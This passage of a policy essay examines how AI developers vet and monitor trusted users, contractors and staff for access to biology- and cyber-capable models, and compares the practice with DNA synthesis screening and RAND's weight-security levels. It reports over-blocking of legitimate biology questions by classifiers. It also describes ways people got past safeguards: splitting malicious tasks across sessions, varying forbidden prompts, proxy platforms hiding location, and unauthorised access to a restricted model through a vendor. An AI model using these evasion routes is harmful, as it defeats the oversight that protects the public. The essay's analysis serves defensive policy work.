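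The customer may use the programme only for activities described in its approved application. These can be broad, and include vaccine development, genomics, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which normally means assessing a biotechnology company before investing in it. An investment firm has no biosafety officer to contact, so the argument for vetting laboratories doesn't apply to every organisation that might qualify.

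In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. All four are large and well known, so their approval reveals little about how OpenAI would judge a little-known applicant.

Rosalind Biodefense followed in May and is more open to smaller groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams as well as companies. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do, which should help catch newly designed sequences that resemble nothing on a list. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a system for engineering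 proteins, partly to study emerging biological threats. This defensive work requires some of the knowledge an attacker would want.

OpenAI's application form, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, has separate sections on biosecurity, access controls and the team's readiness, and limits each answer to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words. Applicants can describe a laboratory's controls in that space but can hardly prove that they work. OpenAI also favours teams that plan to share their results widely. This is sensible for an early-warning system, but an openly distributed protein-design tool could help people nobody has vetted.

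OpenAI's biodefence plan excludes help with dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread more easily. OpenAI uses the definition in US Executive Order 14292. The exclusion covers planning and troubleshooting as well as experiments. Under the plan, even a national laboratory with impeccable controls should not get this help.

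### Anthropic's limits on biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost every biology question to an older, less capable Opus model, which answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned about the rerouting.

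Anthropic's reason was that its own tests had found the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make biological weapons. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* says the company later reported examples in which people could have used its systems to help develop such weapons, and that this claim met some scepticism.

In August Anthropic loosened the limits. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate acceptable questions from risky ones, with expert advice, then retrained its classifier on them. Anthropic says this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most.

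Professional biologists gained much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Honest work in these fields can look dangerous. To develop a live vaccine, for example, a scientist has to grow the pathogen she wants to stop. The 85% is an average over everyone's questions, so a virologist could have seen almost no change. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier lets through.

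Scientists who joined Anthropic's scheme for free and discounted subscriptions faced the same limit. Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would have to keep using Opus-class models for now, and that it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos. By then it had enrolled the first participants. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon".

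Enrolment has since opened. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and vetted organisations receive the model. Anthropic names three access levels for cybersecurity but none for biology, and it doesn't say what credentials an applicant needs or what part the government plays in the decision. A small biotechnology company therefore can't judge its chances of getting access as well as the small testing firm that wants Red Team Access.

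Anthropic's 30-day data retention for safety monitoring also applies to Mythos by default. A drug company may dislike this, because its questions can reveal molecules it has not yet patented. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, some cybersecurity customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no exemption for life scientists.

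Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives some idea of how much users gain from approval. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore reduce performance on science in general very little.

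Safeguards matter more in protein design. On a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in drug discovery, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, which was better than the previous Mythos model. Restricting Mythos models to vetted scientists would therefore protect little if the safeguards on Opus were weak. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure help with weapons.

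### How DNA companies judge their customers

Companies that make synthetic DNA were deciding whom to trust with dangerous biology long before AI developers were. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet, and the company builds the DNA and mails it. Careful companies use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and they confirm who the customer is and where they work.

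The US Department of Health and Human Services published guidance on these checks in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Under the guidance, companies should look for warning signs, such as a buyer who is evasive about the purpose of the order or wants unusual shipping arrangements. When a sequence matches something dangerous, the company should establish that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. The company might ask about the planned experiment, look for the buyer's publications or contact the institution's biosafety officer. Someone with no affiliation will struggle to provide the evidence that a university virologist usually can.

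Test orders have exposed weaknesses in both checks. In 2006 the Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA, 78 letters long and altered to make it harmless, and had it delivered to a residential address in London. The supplier had not recognised the sequence, and it completed the sale despite the residential address.

In a larger test reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. Of those companies, 36 shipped the DNA. Turning the fragments into a live virus would take considerable skill, but the result still shows a weakness in customer screening. Companies ask their hardest questions only after the software flags a sequence, so a buyer who disguises the order can avoid those questions.

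The rules were weak at the start of 2026. The US guidance is voluntary. In 2024 the White House told recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, and they missed the deadline. He did this in Executive Order 14292, from which OpenAI takes its definition of dangerous research. Britain's 2024 guidance is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but they can't take effect until the European Parliament and national governments approve them.

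A company that follows the guidance pays for checks, while a competitor can skip them and deliver sooner. AI developers are similarly tempted to skip checks, because a biologist they turn away may go to another developer.

### From an order to a conversation

AI developers can borrow the questions about institution and purpose almost unchanged. OpenAI already requires the purpose to fit the applicant's mission, so a dairy laboratory's request for help with influenza should stand out, just as its order for influenza genes would. Developers could also contact the biosafety officer using details from the university's website rather than a telephone number the applicant supplies.

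The check on the order is harder for AI developers to copy. A DNA order is a fixed string of letters, and the company can hold it for a week while it makes enquiries. A conversation can begin with growing harmless cells, move to a virus and end with equipment, and the user expects each answer in seconds. If the developer approves a topic such as vaccine development in advance, it has to do so without knowing the questions. Anthropic's classifiers examine requests as they come in, but they have to infer from ordinary language whether a request is dangerous, while a DNA company can check a sequence against a database.

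Attackers can split up a project by ordering fragments from several DNA companies or putting innocent-looking questions to several models, so that each supplier sees only its own part. But an AI developer has the advantage of a long record of each customer's questions. It can notice a worrying change of subject and close the account, although it can't take back answers the user has already read.

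DNA screening also matters directly to AI safety. Someone who has persuaded a model to explain how to build a virus may still need to buy the DNA, and a supplier that screens orders well can refuse to sell it. OpenAI wants better synthesis screening, among other defences.

### Whether an institution can vouch for its members

Approving an institution shows that it has rules and that somebody is responsible for them. It is much weaker evidence about any one member. Suppose that 1 researcher in 10,000 is malicious, the rate in the earlier example of job applicants, and that malicious researchers are spread at random. The probability that a group of *n* people contains at least one is:

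P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If one in 10,000 people would misuse access to a model's biological capabilities, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 0.1% for a team of 10, 5% for an institute with 500 researchers, and 39% for a university with 5,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and good employers may well reduce it. But at any given rate, the risk grows with the number of people who share the approval, so a developer should want a short list of named users even from an institution it trusts completely.

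Bruce Ivins's institute at Fort Detrick would probably have done well on OpenAI's forms, because it had a defensive mission, expert staff, guarded laboratories and government oversight. But the institute's good standing was not evidence that anyone had looked into Ivins's past.

The argument for institutional vetting is that a university can watch its researchers in ways a developer can't. Supervisors know what their staff are supposed to be working on, and colleagues may notice when somebody's questions have nothing to do with the project. OpenAI tries to use this by requiring a reporting channel and a named overseer in its terms. But the sailors at Bangor also had colleagues who noticed things and kept quiet. A university can confirm on a form that it has a reporting channel, but the form doesn't show whether a doctoral student would use it to report the professor who controls her career.

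Institutions also delegate decisions about who gets access. In Anthropic's subscription scheme for scientists, the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its other researchers. That is reasonable for a discount on models with ordinary safeguards, but with reduced safeguards the same arrangement would let a professor vouch for a visiting student she met last week. The developer could ask the institution to tie each person's access to an approved project and remove them when it ends. This would create some paperwork for the university and limit how many people an unwise professor could let in.

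None of this helps if the person vouching is the insider. Before he became a suspect, Ivins was one of the experts who helped the FBI examine the anthrax from the letters.

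## Monitoring approved users and withdrawing access

Suppose the six-person testing firm gets Red Team Access in November. By the following summer, two of its testers have left, a third is deep in debt, and a fourth lets a friend use his laptop. The registration, certificates and redacted report that the firm used to get approved are all still genuine, but the developer can't learn about any of these changes from them. Nuclear employers handle this problem by monitoring staff for as long as they hold the job, whereas an AI developer can monitor only what comes through the firm's account.

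Requests made through an approved customer's account may not even come from that customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the thieves by vetting the company, however carefully it did so.

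### Limits on who can use an approval

Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that after Anthropic approves an organisation, an administrator must attach the approval to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members, before anyone gets access. Security programmes can't go on the default workspace, and on enterprise plans the administrator assigns them to a role rather than a workspace. The hospital's engineer can therefore work with reduced safeguards while the billing office, under the same contract, keeps the ordinary ones. The cheaper Team plan can't separate users, so approval covers all of them, and Anthropic offers only Defense Access on that plan.

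Seat limits are meant to stop an approval from spreading as staff come and go. Going over the limit suspends access for everyone, so a large company has a reason to delete former employees' accounts promptly. The limit has little effect at a firm with 6 testers and 75 seats, which could leave a former employee's account open for years without reaching it.

Bans on resale cover access that someone deliberately passes on. Anthropic found one account relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic would have learned nothing about those customers by checking the account holder's identity. A developer can enforce the ban only by comparing an account's requests over time for signs that many people are using it.

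### Why developers want records

A classifier that examines one request at a time misses anything that only becomes clear from several. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building surveillance malware, but that the safeguards did worse when the group broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. The repetition makes an accident very unlikely, which one prompt alone would not show.

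Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people investigate some of those flags. Anthropic used both to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Human investigation matters because honest security staff regularly trigger the filters, and penetration testers would soon lose access if every block led to removal. Anthropic tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

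Anthropic normally requires everyone in its security programme to let it keep records. Approved users therefore accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals. A customer already exempt from record retention has both weaker safeguards and less monitoring, so Anthropic relies heavily on its initial assessment of that customer being correct.

### Who holds the records

Banks, law firms and hospitals often have duties that make it hard to let a supplier keep their data. Many had chosen zero data retention, under which the developer processes a request and then discards the text. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended that option by default for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that keep the records but prevent their own employees from accessing them.

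| Arrangement | What it keeps | Where | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for Mythos-class models | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | Automated systems, and a few approved Anthropic reviewers if something is flagged |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Recent activity, including prompts and answers | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
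| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers | Storage the customer controls | Automated systems and the customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted logs of customer content | OpenAI's infrastructure | Automated systems, and people only if the law requires it |

Under its standard rule, Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

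Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative, in which automated systems scan a moving window of the customer's traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons. The systems send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys and whether to rule out review by Anthropic's staff. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, a company that takes this option has to find people to answer the alerts.

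OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert about suspected misuse, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The company can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. It already requires customers to use the system if they want GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them.

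Sending alerts to the customer works well against an outsider or a lone insider. If the extortionist steals the engineer's login, the hospital's security team can phone her and cancel the login within minutes, faster than Anthropic could work out what had happened. But if the testing firm is a front for criminals, the alert warns them that someone has noticed. OpenAI's signal at least lets OpenAI act against the whole organisation, although it would be acting on a category and a severity score. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn about a customer that ignored the alerts.

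Anthropic's system was still not generally available in November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers may use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications until it is. Filters still check each request, but Anthropic has no stored text to search for the patterns it cited as its reason for keeping records. Anthropic can withdraw this option from a customer that misuses it.

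### The life-science researchers

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists who had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. It had ended their access, mostly in May. All five cases involved users who had got around Anthropic's ban on certain countries, so it had not vetted and approved them. The cases still show what a developer can learn from its records and how much it can't.

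The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. The research could also help develop vaccines. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilian scientists but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

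Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to several companies' models while hiding their locations. Many were virologists, some with links to military institutions. The platform used a zero-retention service, which kept the content of their requests from Anthropic. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find and alerted governments and other developers, but the operator was back within days. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners, and later material showed that the chikungunya research had advanced.

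Another scientist, apparently at a credible institution, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models would have blocked this, so the scientist used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly helped with clerical work, data analysis and study design, and that the benefit was limited.

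The remaining cases concerned pox viruses, venoms and toxins. The classifiers allowed this work, as Anthropic intended, because they were built to keep novices away from known weapons and this was expert research with plausible medical uses. One researcher told Claude to describe toxins vaguely in official progress reports. Vague descriptions might conceal a weapons project, but scientists also describe unpublished work vaguely so that rivals can't copy it.

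Anthropic knew that these people were working scientists, that several had state support, and that they had disguised their location. It did not know their aims, and it does not claim that any of them meant harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because of that uncertainty. This protects scientists who may be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's reading of the evidence.

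In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because of their location. Location is much easier to establish than intent, and relying on it meant the company didn't have to decide whether a project was meant to produce a medicine or a weapon. Scientists in countries that Anthropic serves therefore can't tell from these bans what kind of research might lead the company to withdraw their access.

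Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An investigator would therefore mostly be reading harmless work, even in a group chosen because it looked suspicious.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with some data retention. The cases support data retention better than they support trusted-user programmes. Records let Anthropic follow the bird flu project over weeks, and zero retention hid much of what the chikungunya platform's customers were doing. But a vetting programme would tend to admit a scientist at a credible institution, if that institution were in a country Anthropic serves.

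### OpenAI's verification error

Developers also withdraw access from people who have done nothing wrong, as OpenAI did after the technical fault in its identity checks. OpenAI treats the affected members of Daybreak Blue as new applicants under its current requirements, which may be stricter than those they first met.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of accounts, the date or the nature of the fault. If the fault had let people through without a proper check, OpenAI had a case for acting at once, since some of them might have been impostors. The members kept their ordinary ChatGPT accounts and chats, but an engineer analysing malware during an attack on her hospital would have met more refusals.

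A grace period like the one OpenAI gave members to get hardware keys would have let honest people verify again without losing access, but any impostors would also have kept reduced refusals for a few more weeks. OpenAI could also have put the affected members at the front of the queue and promised to restore anyone who passed. Because the mistake was OpenAI's, its members arguably should not bear the risk of a fresh review.

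### Notice, reasons and appeal

People who lose Daybreak access because a security setting or plan changed get a notice and can look up which requirement to fix. OpenAI tells less to people who fail its identity check. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its security program "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Unlike the nuclear weapons program, Anthropic sets no deadline for giving reasons.

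AI companies can take measures short of removing a user. Anthropic can warn or suspend a user. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can end zero data retention for a particular customer on particular models, and its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI must tell the customer in writing beforehand. This lets honest customers decide what to send, but it also gives dishonest ones a chance to change their behavior or move to another provider.

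Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for appeals against bans of every kind, without separating vetted professionals from other users. From January to June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Just over 10% of appeals succeeded, and the reversals amount to about 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage measures the share of bans that were wrong, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest person may give up and use another company's model.

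Even a justified ban can come too late. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped further help from Claude, but the platform kept working because it runs on local models.

Records matter to both the company and the person appealing. If the hospital's engineer triggers an alert while testing her own systems, the text of her requests is the best evidence of what she was doing. OpenAI has no text to examine under full zero retention. Under Private Safety Processing, the hospital has the text and can choose to share it, but the requests may include patient records that it isn't allowed to share.

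## Screening the staff and contractors of AI developers

An extortionist who can't pass as a legitimate customer could apply for a job with an AI developer or one of its contractors. People in these jobs can often do things with a model that no approved customer can. Someone who rates a model's answers may work on a version without the usual filters, and an engineer who maintains the filters may be able to switch them off. A smaller group can access the model's parameters, also called weights, and anyone who copies those no longer needs an account to use the model.

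*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, explains why stealing a model's weights would be so damaging. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights of such a model could avoid that expense and run it for less than half a cent per 750 words, without classifiers or monitoring.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and described five levels of protection for weights. Each level adds to the ones below it. The table lists the main measures that apply to people.

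| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Security training for new employees |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular compulsory training and mock phishing attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks for everyone, repeated screening and limits on who has access |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A reliability programme, integrity tests and a way to report suspicions outside the company |
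| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and key staff get physical protection |

RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model for level 2, though it notes that they are one of the biggest risks. A company can therefore reach that level with strong passwords and guarded data centres and still have its model weights stolen by a bribed engineer.

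Level 3 is the first level that should stop him. The company checks everyone's background and, every six months, rescreens anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Copying a whole model requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive.

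The limit on output slows down a thief whom screening missed. RAND suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, and some frontier models took up 1,000 gigabytes or more in 2024. A researcher who used the whole quota to steal a 1,000-gigabyte model would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less. At a tenth, one thief would need about eight years, but ten working together would need only ten months. The quota is therefore a strong defence against a lone insider but a weaker one against a group, though a group also has more chances to be detected.

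For level 4, RAND recommends something comparable to the military's Personnel Reliability Program for people with direct access to the weights. It also suggests occasional integrity tests, though it concedes that nobody knows how well they predict behaviour. The better reason to use them is that some forms of testing have deterred misconduct.

RAND also wants staff to report suspicious colleagues. It cites a Defense Department study of people convicted of taking data from their employers, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Training could lead people to report some of those observations, but the study doesn't show that anyone noticed anything in the other 60%.

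These recommendations are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about the limits on access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The most contested measures at levels 4 and 5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

### What developers promise and what outsiders have checked

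According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company encrypts the weights of unreleased models, keeps detailed logs and uses controls such as approval by more than one person. OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with California's law on frontier AI, so it is a stronger commitment than a blog post. Anthropic lists two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data among the safeguards in ASL-3, its standard for protecting more dangerous models.

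Anthropic's earlier policy nevertheless left out the insiders who could do the most damage. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum critique, quotes a passage that excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the scope of ASL-3. The policy defined them as people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access, which describes most of the people in a position to steal the weights.

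Anthropic has since changed the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi's commentary on the 2026 version, reports that the company's security must now protect against insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4. But the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it wants required of every developer, so the industry recommendation does not by itself commit Anthropic to following it.

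Outsiders have publicly checked little of this. OpenAI says its security programme is aligned with the ISO 27001 standard and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. An auditor can confirm that two people approved each request in a sample, but can't show that both were honest.

The US government vets some OpenAI employees itself. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel security specialist* describes a role handling security clearances for staff on classified programmes. An engineer who works only on commercial models may never need a clearance.

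Developers also do not announce which of RAND's levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. If so, they have only begun to adopt the first set of measures meant to stop insiders.

A company can also change its staffing without changing its published framework. *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* (Zafar) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI dismissed members of its insider-risk team, which guards against leaks of model weights and other secrets. OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the team. The dismissals don't prove that protection got worse, but an outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether it had.

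IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers confidentially give regulators their indicators of insider threat. A regulator could then check whether developers do what they promised, without making public any information that could help thieves.

### Contractors with the filters off

Anthropic's experience with its contractors shows how much a company can miss when it assesses itself. AI developers pay many people to talk to models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed about this work in its August 2026 Risk Report.

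From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so nobody reviewed the requests that the classifiers would have flagged.

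Anthropic left the vetting of these people to outside vendors. It now says many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the lower tier of chemical and biological attackers it plans for. It also says that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the necessary access. At the illustrative rate of 1 malicious person in 10,000, a workforce of that size would include about five.

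To look for misuse, Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clear misuse.

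That is reassuring about the 62 but much less so about the red-teaming, where an attacker would have had the best excuse for asking about weapons. If 5% of those transcripts were malicious, a random sample of 30 would have about a one in five chance of containing none of them. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, even though the gap already existed. An outside auditor might have asked who else could use the models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can require an external audit of Anthropic's risk reports, had not requested one by August.

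OpenAI's written rules for suppliers, *Professional services security measures*, require subcontractors to assess their security risks at least once a year, monitor compliance with their own policies and discipline staff where appropriate. These rules help only if OpenAI checks that suppliers follow them.

### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

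The group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Someone then employed at an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped. The group described its motive as curiosity. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays the source's claim that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, but that claim came from the group itself, which had a strong reason to make it.

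Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had reached its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. It did not at that point confirm who was involved or what they had done with the model.

The August Risk Report describes what looks like the same incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models beyond their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning of the problem. It reports that nobody took model weights, accessed customer data or broke into its core networks.

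The dates fit, but The Next Web doesn't connect the two accounts. One concerns members of an online forum, while the other mentions only contractors. The public still doesn't know who the outsiders were or what they asked the model. If the incidents are the same, Anthropic failed to notice the access for about two weeks, then reacted quickly to the tip.

David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that each addition to the list made a leak more likely. His further conclusion that China must already have got in is a guess. His point about numbers is sound, but the outsiders came in through a supplier to Anthropic, so even a much shorter list of partners might not have kept them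 out.

When only a vetted list of organizations can access a model, the least controlled one can account for most of the risk of a leak. Suppose 50 partners each have a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a given year and one careless vendor has a 20% chance. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 24%. Perfect security at all 50 partners would reduce it only to 20%, whereas bringing the vendor up to the partners' standard would reduce it to about 5%.

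### Employees with somebody else's name

North Korea has exploited a weakness in hiring checks on a large scale. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities. Cloudflare's *Defeating the deepfake* explains that the employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The address belongs to an accomplice who keeps many such machines running, and the real worker controls the laptop from another country. Because the login is valid and the company owns the device, ordinary security software detects nothing wrong.

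In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, deceived more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. Much of this fraud aims to earn wages for the North Korean state, but Cloudflare notes that the workers also steal intellectual property.

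A background check fails when someone applies under another person's identity, because the investigator looks up the person named on the application, who has no convictions and may have an excellent credit record. Video interviews help less than they used to, since applicants can use AI to answer questions and to produce convincing identity documents.

Cloudflare's remedy is to make new employees scan an identity document and take a selfie before they can open any company system. It sells this check with a partner, so it benefits if the problem looks serious and the check looks effective. A simpler method is to have people collect their laptop in person. Cloudflare calls that costly and impractical for a scattered workforce, and it would be for 50,000 contractors, but travel would cost little for the 100 or so people to whom RAND would give access to the weights.

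Neither method stops someone who applies under their own name. RAND warns that a capable state can train people years in advance to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, without knowing which company will hire them. It can also recruit an honest employee later, through money or threats. A common approach is to persuade someone to break a small rule, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose them unless they do more. Repeated screening might catch this, but the limits on access and the two-person approvals work even if it doesn't.

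### Objections to vetting staff

Strict vetting could exclude many of the people who build these models, because AI companies recruit worldwide and the US government rarely gives security clearances to foreigners. The June 2026 directive similarly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models until the government made exceptions.

Such rules address a real danger. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A researcher with relatives in an authoritarian country could face similar pressure, but that does not make her disloyal. A company that treats her as a suspect gives her a reason to hide any threat she receives. RAND's level 5 instead includes counterintelligence support and protection for staff in sensitive posts. Requiring citizenship also does little to prevent spying for money. Robert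 Hanssen, the FBI's most damaging spy, was a US citizen who said money was his motive.

Vetting also intrudes on private life. The military's reliability programme examines medical records, debts and drinking, and an AI company that copied it would learn things about its engineers that few employers should know. Some engineers would leave for a competitor that didn't run these checks. In response, RAND proposes limiting the most intrusive checks to people with direct access to the weights and using a lighter programme for everyone else.

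That reply works less well for ideas than for weights, because an employee can pass on an idea in a short conversation, which no quota on data will stop. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend dividing knowledge of the techniques that make models better, so that few people hold a complete insight. Against the most capable states, they would add intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers normally make progress by talking to each other, so these measures could slow the work they protect. The paper leaves each company to decide which insights justify that risk.

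Loyalty checks could also silence people who raise safety concerns. WDBO (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced he was resigning because he believed the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop "disgruntled employees", among others. Someone who thinks his employer is endangering the public would fit that description, and he may start collecting documents to prove it, which can look to a security team like the start of a theft.

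Copying the military model without changes would increase the risk that a company uses screening to punish critics. A commander can remove people from nuclear duties because he has lost confidence in them. At an AI company, the manager judging a researcher may be someone whose decision to release a model she has criticised. Companies could reduce the risk by having someone outside her chain of command decide whether to remove her, giving the reasons in writing, as the weapons program does, and allowing an appeal.

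Good security also depends on staff who report problems. If the chief executive is the insider threat, junior staff may be the only ones who notice, and RAND wants them to know how to report it outside the company, for instance to the FBI. A company that punishes complaints about safety will probably receive fewer reports about security too.

California's law on frontier AI forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger to public safety, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Someone who rates answers for an outside vendor probably wouldn't be protected, although they may be the first to notice that the filters are off.

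## How much misuse vetting can prevent

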